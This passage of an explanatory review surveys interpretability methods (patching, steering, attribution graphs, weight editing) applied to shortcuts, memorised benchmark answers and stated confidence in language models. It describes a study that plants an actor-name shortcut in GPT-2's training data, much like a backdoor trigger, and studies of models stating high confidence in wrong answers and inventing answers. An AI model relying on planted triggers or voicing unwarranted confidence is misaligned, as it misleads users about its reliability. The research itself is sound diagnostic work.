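Here LN rescales the vector, W turns it into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers can also apply W to the output z of a single attention or MLP block. The block's direct push towards "mother" over "father" is roughly z · (W_mother − W_father). Together, these calculations show when an answer becomes readable and which blocks push towards it. They don't show what the model would have answered if a block's output had been different, because later layers might have responded to the change.

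*Activation patching* directly tests whether a value inside the network affects the output by copying it from one run into another. If the output changes, that value carries something that matters to the difference between the two runs. Patching can't detect anything the runs have in common, so its results depend on how well the researcher chose the pair.

*Steering* pushes the model's internal values in a chosen direction, by adding a vector or scaling particular neurons. It can show that a change is enough to alter the model's behaviour. However, many directions will change some answers if the push is large enough, so researchers need to compare the result with pushes of the same size in random directions.

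### Shortcuts in models trained for the purpose

These tools are easiest to trust when researchers already know which shortcut the model has learned. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) created a shortcut by inserting actors' names into film reviews. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to label 24,862 reviews as positive or negative.

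Only about 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, but the model came to rely on it. The model correctly labelled 84% of positive reviews when they mentioned the original actor, but 54% when they mentioned the actor from the negative reviews. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model mislabelled every review that contained a misleading name.

To see how the name affected the label, the researchers patched between reviews with the misleading name and the same reviews with a neutral name of the same gender and token count. The largest effects came from a few attention heads in late layers. (Each attention block contains several heads, which compute their attention weights separately.) The most important head attended more to the planted name than to a random one and pushed the output directly towards "negative". The early MLP blocks, especially the first,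 supplied the information about the name that these heads used.

The researchers then measured how much of the shortcut this route explained. Accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with neutral names and 63.5% with the misleading name. When they kept the neutral name in the text and patched in only the values along the route, accuracy fell to 72.1%. The route accounts for a little over half of the drop, and the rest must come from other parts of the network.

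Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of controlled case in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of sums such as

a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d, c = ?

The model had to give the answer without writing any steps. The sums are modulo 23, so results wrap around after 22. When the training problems always listed the steps in order, the model solved every new problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of problems with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven, though it had never trained on problems that long.

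Because Lin and colleagues knew every intermediate result, they could choose pairs for patching in which changing the numbers either changed the result of the second step or left it the same. For example, a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5 and a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10 both give d = 15. In pairs like this, the patching effect faded after the second step, once the different numbers had led to the same result. This is good evidence that the model stores the result of each step and passes it on.

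A second model, trained on the same problems with the steps shuffled, got only about 40% of five-step problems right. On five-step problems listed in order, it scored 92% if no step subtracted a variable, 20% if one step did and 4% if two did. We would expect this from a model that just adds the numbers, keeping the sign in front of each. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, this shortcut gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is right. If the second step is instead b = 3 − a, the shortcut gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, but the right answer is −1, or 22 modulo 23.

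The shortcut was unreliable even on the training data. A quarter of the steps after the first subtracted a variable, so only 0.75⁴, or 32%, of five-step problems had no such step. The model probably learned the shortcut because tracking variables through shuffled steps was much harder to learn. A shortcut can therefore persist through training even if it often fails, as long as the network can't easily learn something better.

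GPT-4o and three other large models from 2024 had similar trouble when they had to answer three-step problems immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. For these models, the only evidence of a shortcut is their scores, which can't show how they computed the answers.

### What spurious rewards change in Qwen2.5-Math

In a model trained on the internet, nobody knows in advance which answers it has memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, looks for recall in one such model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's scores rose on benchmarks it had probably seen before, even when training rewarded wrong answers. The researchers focused on questions the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, and treated them as memorised.

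That assumption is shaky. In a later experiment, the starting model scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions from this group, although it had supposedly got all of them wrong. The model may solve many of them on some attempts and not on others.

The first piece of evidence is a change in *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it is 4 if the model gives each token a probability of ¼. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell during training, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. This means the model was getting worse at predicting the questions. In Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, both perplexities rose.

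This fits recall, but correct answers would also have lower perplexity if the model had become better at mathematics. On LiveMathBench, which was released after Qwen2.5, the perplexity of the answers stayed high. The comparison would be more convincing if accuracy had risen as much there as on MATH-500, but it rose only slightly, so we wouldn't expect much change in perplexity under either explanation.

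The researchers next patched between two models instead of two prompts. They ran the starting model on a question, replaced its activations in a given layer with the trained model's, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. Swapping MLP outputs recovered much more than swapping attention outputs. Recovery was high from the early layers up to layer 20 of 28, then dropped sharply at layer 21.

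The paper identifies layers 18 to 20 as where the model begins to retrieve a memorised answer, and names them the *Functional Anchor*. Patching earlier layers also recovered accuracy, so the patching doesn't single out these layers. Two other measurements support the choice. The vectors for the supposedly memorised questions and for questions the model had always got right moved apart fastest in layers 18 to 20, and a probe separated the two groups best at layer 20. Both measurements depend on the doubtful way of choosing memorised questions.

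The researchers used the logit lens to follow single answers through the layers. In one question, the model had to find a + b, where a < x < b is the solution of −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8, so the correct answer is 4. In a run where the model answered correctly, the MLP block in layer 19 gave an early push towards "4", and the one in layer 23 pushed much more strongly. In a run where it answered 3, the MLP blocks in layers 23 to 25 still pushed towards "4", but the early push was weaker. The paper concludes that the MLP blocks store the answer and that the middle layers determine whether the model retrieves it.

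The two responses also differ in their working, which offers a simpler explanation. The correct response derives −1 < x < 5 before it gives the answer, so "4" could come from adding those bounds. The incorrect one fails to add 1 to the upper bound, leaving it at 4, so its working also contains that number. To isolate recall, the researchers could have measured the push towards "4" before the model wrote any working.

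The paper also reports that training changed the weights most in layers 21 and 22, which it names *Structural Adapters*. The researchers tested this by replacing parts of the trained model's MLP blocks with average or random values and recording how much the output changed. This test measures how strongly the output depends on a block, but not how much training changed the block. They could have measured that change by comparing the block's weights with those of the starting model.

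A more direct test restored the starting model's MLP weights in some layers of the trained model. The accuracies below are for the questions treated as memorised in MATH-500 and MinervaMath, another older benchmark.

| | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78% | 50% |
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that the model had gained on MATH-500, so the changes in those layers contributed to the gain. But these layers may not matter much more than others. On MATH-500, restoring them lowered the score by 4 points per layer, compared with 3 points per layer for layers 21 and 22. On MinervaMath, the drops were 5.3 and 5 points per layer. Restoring three layers from elsewhere in the network would be a useful comparison.

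The changes in these five layers also aren't enough to produce the gain. When the researchers kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, accuracy on MinervaMath was 46%, slightly below the starting model. On LiveMathBench, restoring layers affected the questions the model had always got right more than those it had newly learned to answer. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that layers 18 to 20 hold memorised answers and no general skills.

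The paper's most ambitious experiment uses steering to turn recall up and down. The output of an MLP block is a sum over its neurons,

Σ kᵢ wᵢ

where kᵢ is the activity of neuron i on the current input and wᵢ is a fixed vector. The researchers chose ten neurons in a layer and multiplied their activity by a constant. In layer 18, reducing the activity lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 percentage points, and increasing it raised accuracy by 4.4.

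This effect is small, and it is hard to interpret because the selection favoured neurons whose vectors point towards the tokens of the correct answer. Amplifying those neurons may give the model a hint whether or not it has memorised anything. An appendix repeats the steering in all 28 layers. The accuracies are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 questions per setting, so differences of several points could easily be due to chance. The highest accuracy came from a layer well before layer 18.

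One example does look like recall. The problem is to find the sum of an infinite series of fractions built from Fibonacci numbers, and the correct answer is 2. With the neurons amplified, the model wrote a program and invented its output, a list of partial sums that rose past 2 and reached 2.519. It then concluded that the sums were approaching 2. That answer can't have come from the invented sums, so the model might have remembered it. But the researchers had used the correct answer to help choose the neurons, so amplifying them might have produced the answer instead.

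The researchers also propose auditing a model for recall with a probe at layer 19. The probe scores each question, and if the score is high enough, the program halves the activity of 50 neurons in that layer. The probe fired on 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. The probe never fired on the 30 questions from AIME 2025 or on 100 from LiveMathBench, so the intervention couldn't change accuracy there.

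These results show that the probe is selective, but they are weaker evidence about the neurons. The trained model had answered all 128 questions correctly, so disturbing it could only lower its score. Halving the activity of 50 randomly chosen neurons on the same questions would show how much of the drop is specific to recall.

Llama and OLMo showed no comparable patching or logit-lens patterns, so training with spurious rewards doesn't create them in every model. But these models also gained little accuracy from the training, so patching had little to recover. Qwen3-8B is a better test because it seemed contaminated and improved a lot. Its logit-lens results resembled Qwen2.5-Math's, but its patching results looked more like Llama's. The evidence for this mechanism therefore comes mainly from Qwen2.5-Math, including a smaller 1.5B version tested on 38 questions.

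Recalling an answer would help the model on the benchmark questions, because they were all unaltered, but it would mislead the model in a familiar-pattern error. Running the steering experiment on altered versions of the same MATH-500 questions could show whether the same neurons contribute to these errors. If amplifying the neurons made the model give the original answer more often, and the researchers had chosen the neurons without using that answer, the result would be much stronger evidence that the neurons control recall.

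### A direction between reasoning and recall

Instead of looking for particular neurons, researchers can look for one direction in the residual stream that separates reasoning from recall across many kinds of question. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took the vector h at the last token of each prompt and computed a difference of means at each layer:

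r = (mean of h over reasoning questions) − (mean of h over recall questions)

The reasoning questions included grade-school math problems, and the recall questions included simple factual ones. Hong and colleagues also used MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, and divided its questions by having GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each required. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along the direction r had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating. Base and post-trained models had similar patterns in three of the four families tested, which suggests that the distinction mostly forms during next-token training.

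Researchers can intervene on this direction in two ways. They can add a multiple of it to the vector,

h ← h + αr

or remove the part of the vector that lies along it,

h ← h − r̂ (r̂ · h)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The second operation is an *ablation*. If r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), for example, then r̂ · h = 2.6, and the ablation leaves (1.44, −1.08), which is perpendicular to r̂. Adding r tests whether more of it changes the answers, while ablation tests whether the model needs it. Hong and colleagues' main results come from adding and subtracting r.

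The researchers added the direction r on reasoning questions and subtracted it on recall questions, after tuning α on separate examples. Accuracy on the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions rose from 29.2% to 44.7% for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 20.8% to 21.7% for Mistral 7B. On GSM8K, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 4.1 points. These results are evidence that the direction affects performance. However, the researchers decided whether to add or subtract r for each question, and the difficulty with an altered twin is knowing when to stop relying on recall.

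Another test used 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and whose position along r did not match GPT-4o's rating. Pushing the model to the other side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. Because accuracy started at 0%, changing the model's answers could not lower it, so a random push would have been a helpful comparison.

One of these questions asks how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of another wave. The model worked out that the wavelength was a quarter as long and wrongly concluded that the speed was also a quarter of the other wave's. When the researchers pushed it towards recall, the model correctly answered that the frequency doesn't affect the speed. Pushing a model towards reasoning won't necessarily stop it from using the wrong method.

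Hong and colleagues came closest to testing altered twins when they used GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with changed numbers and other details. Pushing models away from reasoning lowered their accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a slight push even raised GSM8K accuracy a little. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the models had memorised some of the original answers. The test can reveal a recalled answer but not a recalled method, because the original method still solves the new versions.

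The direction might also separate topics rather than ways of answering. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) took 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions, matched for length, and found that one direction in Qwen3-0.6B separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.991, and in a preliminary comparison without length matching, prompt length alone reached 0.994. Hong and colleagues' direction worked across several subjects and two languages, which makes vocabulary a less likely explanation for their results but doesn't rule it out.

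Nabi also tested whether the direction persists after reinforcement learning by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained with GRPO on GSM8K. A direction newly fitted to the trained model also separated the two groups perfectly, but it differed a lot from the original. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.45 across the 28 layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network.

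The old direction hadn't disappeared entirely. Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude, so an average cosine of 0.45 is far from chance. The perfect score after training was measured with the new direction, so it doesn't show how well the old one would still work. Nabi studied only one small model and made no interventions.

Even so, an investigator who compares checkpoints should refit the direction at each one. If a model's position along the base model's direction changes after RLVR, the model may have begun to answer differently, or the direction may have moved.

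### Removing memorised text from the weights

Another approach is to look for memorised material in the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire (2025) did this using the curvature of the loss, which also appears in influence functions. They split weight matrices into components and estimated how sharply the average loss would rise if each one changed.

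Suppose one component matters only for a single memorised passage. Its curvature is 100 on that passage and zero on 999 others, so its average is 0.1. A second component helps a little with every passage and has a curvature of 1 on each, so its average is ten times higher. Components used for memorised text should therefore tend to have low average curvature, and researchers can find them without knowing what the model has memorised.

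To estimate the curvature for a weight matrix W, the team used an input matrix and a gradient matrix, as EK-FAC does. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the input matrix, and uᵢ and λᵢ those of the gradient matrix. Then

W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, with cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

and the estimated curvature of each component is λᵢμⱼ. The team kept the components with the highest curvature until they made up 60% of the total, and set the others to zero.

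They made this edit in the MLP blocks of three layers of OLMo 2 7B. Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word, and afterwards it completed 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on other text from 19.0 to 22.8. A simpler edit, which ignored curvature and removed the smallest components of the matrices, worked about as well, reducing the rates to 3.0% on the memorised passages and 17.5% on the quotations. The experiment shows that researchers can remove much of this recall from the weights, but it doesn't show that they need curvature to do it.

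The edit affected some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had memorised many sums or whether precise calculation depends on specialised components that few other tasks use. Low curvature therefore doesn't prove that a component stores memorised material.

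The edit affected common facts much less than rare ones. Accuracy on questions about who runs a company, one of the rarest kinds of fact tested, fell by 78% relative to the unedited model, while accuracy on the most common kinds barely changed. The answer to a famous puzzle is probably more like a common fact, so this edit might remove long quotations but leave the puzzle's template in place. Researchers could check by giving the edited model both the original surgeon puzzle and its altered version.

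### Patching a puzzle against its altered twin

The experiments above don't compare a famous puzzle with an altered version of it, but an investigator with an open-weight model could combine their methods to make that comparison.

Patching is easiest when both prompts have the same number of tokens. The usual surgeon puzzle has a matching twin in which the boy's mother dies in the crash instead of his father, so the surgeon is his father. Both prompts should say that the boy has one mother and one father, and ask which of them the surgeon is.

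The investigator also needs an unfamiliar story with the same two versions, perhaps about a piano teacher who refuses to mark her or his own son's exam. If the model answers both versions correctly, it can do the reasoning. Its internal values on this story also show how it represents the changed detail when it uses that detail. These comparisons need many stories, since any single story could be unusual.

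Suppose the score s from the checkpoint comparison, log p(mother) − log p(father), is 7 on the original and 3 on the twin. The model still strongly favours "mother" on the twin, but the edit has lowered the score.

To trace how the edit affects the output, the investigator copies the residual-stream vector at the changed word from the original into the twin, one layer at a time. Before the first layer, this changes the word back, so s rises from 3 to 7. In later layers the effect at this position should fade, because attention has already carried the information elsewhere. Repeating the procedure at later words, and finally at the last token, shows where the information goes. The investigator can then copy the outputs of individual attention heads and MLP blocks in the same way to see which ones carry it.

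If s is 7 on both prompts, this kind of swap may reveal very little, since both runs give the same answer with the same confidence. The investigator then has to remove the template's influence. One way is to find the blocks that push towards "mother" more strongly on the surgeon puzzle than on the unfamiliar stories, and replace their outputs with averages from those stories. The mother should die in half of the stories and the father in the other half, so that the averages don't reveal which parent died.

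The three outcomes below are idealised examples. In the first row, the investigator trains a probe on the unfamiliar stories to detect which parent died, then applies it to the last token of each surgeon prompt.

| | Edit never reaches the answer | Edit arrives but isn't used | Edit is overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for which parent died | no better than chance | works | works |
| s on original / twin | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 3 |
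| s without the template | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / −2 |

In the last column, the template adds 5 to the score, and the fact about which parent died adds 2 or −2. Without the template, the model gives "father" 88% of the probability on the twin. Since the investigator has added no information about the edit, that would be strong evidence that the model had registered the edit and that the template had outweighed it.

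If the score is the same on both prompts after removing the template, the probe helps distinguish the other two cases. A model could retain the changed words well enough to quote them, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, without using them to choose an answer. The probe would then detect the edit even though the edit didn't affect the answer.

A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't detect. The investigator can also take the difference between the mean vectors for the two versions of the unfamiliar stories and add it to the last-token vector on the twin. If the model now answers "father", its later layers can use the information when it is present, so attention probably didn't carry it to that token. If the answer doesn't change, the later layers may not be using the information, or the model may represent it differently in the surgeon puzzle.

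A search through hundreds of blocks will find some that seem to matter by chance, so the investigator should choose the blocks using half of the puzzle pairs and test them on the other half. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen blocks would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. If the model reasons at length, the investigator should apply these tests at the point where the model chooses its approach, before its written reasoning determines the answer.

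The same measurements can also help trace the error to a stage of training. If the template's push grows from 5 in the base model to 8 after DPO while the edit's push stays at −2, DPO has strengthened the template. If the template's push stays at 5 but the edit's push weakens from −4 to −2, DPO has made the model less responsive to the edit. Either change would make the model more likely to answer "mother" to the twin, so we couldn't distinguish them from its answers alone.

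## Finding where confidence is produced inside the network

Suppose a model answers "mother" to the altered surgeon puzzle and states 95% confidence. It may have checked the answer against the question and made a mistake, or it may have stated 95% because it recognised the puzzle, regardless of its answer. In the first case, the investigator should look for components that compare the answer with the question. In the second, the source of the confidence should be active before the model answers.

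Most of the relevant experiments use factual questions, such as which sport a person plays, because researchers can easily check whether a model knows the answer.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

Activation patching and steering work best when an investigator already has some idea of where to look. An *attribution graph* can suggest where by mapping the internal steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

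A single neuron is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks. The substitute uses 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, which researchers identify by reading passages that activate the feature.

Each active feature is a node in the graph. The arrow from feature i to feature j has a weight of roughly

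(activity of i) × (change in j's input per unit of i)

so a positive weight means that i helps to activate j, and a negative one means that i suppresses it. The researchers work back from the output token, drop the weak arrows and group features with similar meanings by hand.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the substitute network, the team tested the route through Texas on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

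### Known names and the default refusal

When the team asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologised and replied that it had no record of him. When they left out the chat format and gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". Next-token training rewards that kind of guess, and developers later train chat models to decline to answer when they lack the information.

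Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that make the model more likely to apologize instead of answering. The chat format activates these features, so declining seems to be the default, and features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features, and the model answers.

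Suppose, as an invented example, that the chat format adds 4 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, an unfamiliar name like Batkin adds 2, and a very familiar name like Jordan subtracts 7. If the feature is active only when the total is above zero, it is active for Batkin (6) but not for Jordan (−3). A moderately familiar name that subtracts 5 gives −1, so the feature stays inactive and the model answers whether or not it knows what the user asked.

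Something like this seems to have happened when the team asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the team suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

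Most of the other interventions also fit this account. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. But activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make it decline the Jordan question, and the team often had to activate features far above their normal levels. The team concluded that it had found only part of the mechanism. The experiments also tested only whether the model answers, not how confident it is when it does.

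### Earlier evidence from open models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about films, songs, cities and basketball players. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

They then used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that approximate a residual-stream vector x with a few directions from a large dictionary:

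x ≈ b + Σ aⱼ dⱼ

Here b is a constant vector, each dⱼ is a direction, and most of the activities aⱼ are zero. For each direction, the team computed

s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

separately for the four types of name. They chose the direction whose lowest score was highest, so that it had to work for cities as well as films. They found a direction for unknown names the same way, with the sign of s reversed.

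When researchers added the unknown-name direction to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer nearly every question about unknown names. Adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often, and in one example it invented an answer about a made-up player. The added vectors were about twice as long as the vector they changed, so they could have had unintended effects. A better test altered the weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction, and the model then declined much less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama.

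The team found these directions in the base model, yet they also affected refusals in the chat model. This suggests that next-token training had already produced a signal for familiar names, and that post-training connected it to refusing to answer. The same directions had only a small effect when the team asked the model whether it was sure it knew a particular name. The unmodified model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. So a signal that controls refusals may have little influence on what a model says about its own knowledge.

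### What attribution graphs leave out

Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention. The heads that carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even when the name was known.

An attribution graph can't explain that change, because it uses the original model's attention weights and holds them fixed. It can show what information moved between two positions, but not why the model attended there. If attention never carried the edit in an altered puzzle to the answer, the investigator may need to know why the model attended where it did.

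The substitute network also doesn't reproduce the MLP blocks exactly. Researchers add *error nodes* to make up the difference, but can't interpret them. If error nodes supply most of the push towards "mother", the graph shows how much of the explanation is missing, but not what the missing part is.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases are successes. Even a readable graph can leave it unclear how the model reached its answer. In one example, a man had fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, promoted this answer, but the listed symptoms activated them only weakly. The team couldn't tell whether the model was comparing diagnoses or had just learned a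 template of asking about chest pain whenever a case involves the heart.

Reading a graph by hand takes one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe and group the features in graphs of Gemma 2 2B, at a cost of about 3 to 61 cents per graph. GPT-5 mini found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known steps.

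*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grouped neurons by the input tokens that affect them and the output tokens they promote, then used language models to label the groups. Each label was scored by how well another model could use it to predict the group's behaviour. On questions like the Dallas one, automatic labels scored about the same as human labels for inputs (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and higher for outputs (0.81 and 0.65). Automatic labelling could make it practical to compare graphs for hundreds of puzzles and their twins. But ADAG also treats attention weights as fixed, so it has the same limitation.

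### A confidence signal stored after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied stated confidence directly. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to rate each answer, without any reasoning, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The model can only attend to earlier tokens, so at the line break right after the answer, it hasn't yet processed the request for a rating. If an intervention there changes the rating, the model must have stored something relevant to confidence before processing that request.

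The team built a steering direction by subtracting the average vector for 25 low-confidence answers from the average for 25 high-confidence ones. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the direction at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or just before the answer.

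In the patching test, the team replaced the answer's token vectors with averages, and the ratings fell to the lowest step. Restoring the original vector at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's vector recovered none. So the line break carries some of the information, but much of it reaches the rating in other ways. In another test, the team stopped all later tokens from attending to the answer, which changed 70% of the ratings. When the team let only the line break attend to the answer, 40% changed.

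Kumaran and colleagues argue that the stored signal is an assessment of how well the answer fits the question. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, and the vector at the line break explained another 38%. The vector just before the answer predicted about 20% of the variation, compared with about 75% at the line break. The model had already read the full question before it answered, so this difference is evidence that familiarity with the subject is not the whole explanation.

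But the assessment wasn't especially accurate. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token log-probability, so whatever else went into the ratings didn't make them better at identifying errors. The 38% figure also comes from layer 40, well after the layers where interventions at the line break worked best, so some of that information may not affect the rating.

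### Ten components that raise stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked specifically for the source of high confidence in wrong answers. They studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The team measured its preference for a high rating just before it gave one:

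D = (average score of tokens for high ratings) − (average score of tokens for low ratings)

For each wrong answer, they ran the model again with the correct answer in its place. They kept the cases where D fell sharply, meaning that the model had been more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. Then they scored each connection between components by

(output with the model's answer − output with the correct answer) × (average slope of D)

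with the slope averaged over five points between the two runs. This approximates patching every connection separately, which would take far more computation. A component's score is the sum over its connections.

In Qwen, nine of the ten highest-scoring components on PopQA, one of the question sets, were MLP blocks, mostly in the last third of the network. Eight of the ten also ranked in the top ten on both other question sets. In Llama, several high-scoring early blocks had no effect when changed one at a time, so a high score alone doesn't show that a component matters.

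The team then either replaced the outputs of the top ten components at the final token with averages from the runs with correct answers, or steered them by subtracting part of the average difference between the two kinds of run. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on all questions, including those the models answered correctly. The last column uses the best steering strength for each row, chosen on the same questions, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of steering.

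| | Before | Outputs replaced | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

These large changes from only ten components show that the components affect stated confidence. They don't show that the models became better at recognising their mistakes. A model that is right 20% of the time and states 20% confidence on every question has an ECE of 0, although its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

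The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), helps to detect this problem. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The better ECE therefore probably came at the cost of less informative confidence. (The model that always states 20% would have a Brier score of 0.16.)

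Zhao and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models. The reward pressures described earlier could have created or strengthened these components, but testing this would require running the search on base models and later checkpoints.

### A real assessment or a high default

The two studies of stated confidence seem to disagree about what it reflects. Kumaran and colleagues describe it as an assessment of the answer, while Zhao and colleagues suggest that the components they found may impose high confidence by default, whether or not the answer is right.

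The main evidence for a default comes from a control experiment on Qwen. In one example, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the correct answer was "politician". The team replaced the model's wrong answers with four kinds of substitute:

| Substitute | Example | Average change in D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
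| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The model strongly preferred a high rating for its own answer. This preference was much weaker for substitutes, and the drop was about the same whether the substitute was right, plausible or absurd. A fixed default would have left D high in every case, so this looks more like confidence in whatever the model itself would say.

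The conclusion is also limited because the team searched for components using only cases where the correct answer lowered confidence, which made them unlikely to find components that respond to correctness. When they searched the cases where the correct answer raised confidence, none of the top ten components were the same. The network may therefore contain some components that respond to correctness and others that don't.

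Both accounts could be partly right. Gemma may store an imperfect assessment at the line break, and later components may push the rating up before the model states it. Zhao and colleagues intervened only at the final token, so they didn't test the earlier signal. The models also differ a lot in size. To compare the accounts directly, researchers could insert correct and incorrect substitute answers into Gemma's prompt, then test whether the stored signal tracks correctness or just drops whenever the answer isn't the model's own.

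### From familiar names to familiar puzzles

None of these experiments used altered puzzles, so it is only an inference that familiar-pattern errors arise the same way as the Karpathy mistake, with a famous puzzle suppressing doubt as a famous name does. The two cases also differ in that the Karpathy question required a fact that the model apparently couldn't recall, whereas an altered puzzle contains the information needed to answer it.

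An investigator would first have to find features that are active on many famous puzzles and their altered versions, but not on unfamiliar puzzles written in the same style. Altering a puzzle might switch these features off, since small edits to names changed the model's response in published examples from Ferrando and colleagues. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated the known-name direction, while "Turquoise Submarine" activated the unknown-name one. If an edit to a puzzle switches the familiarity features off and the model still answers "mother", those features can't be sustaining the error.

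The investigator should also measure confidence in both answers on both versions of the puzzle, by presenting each answer as the model's own. An unfamiliar story with a wrong answer provides a comparison. In an idealised case, the possible sources of confidence would produce these results:

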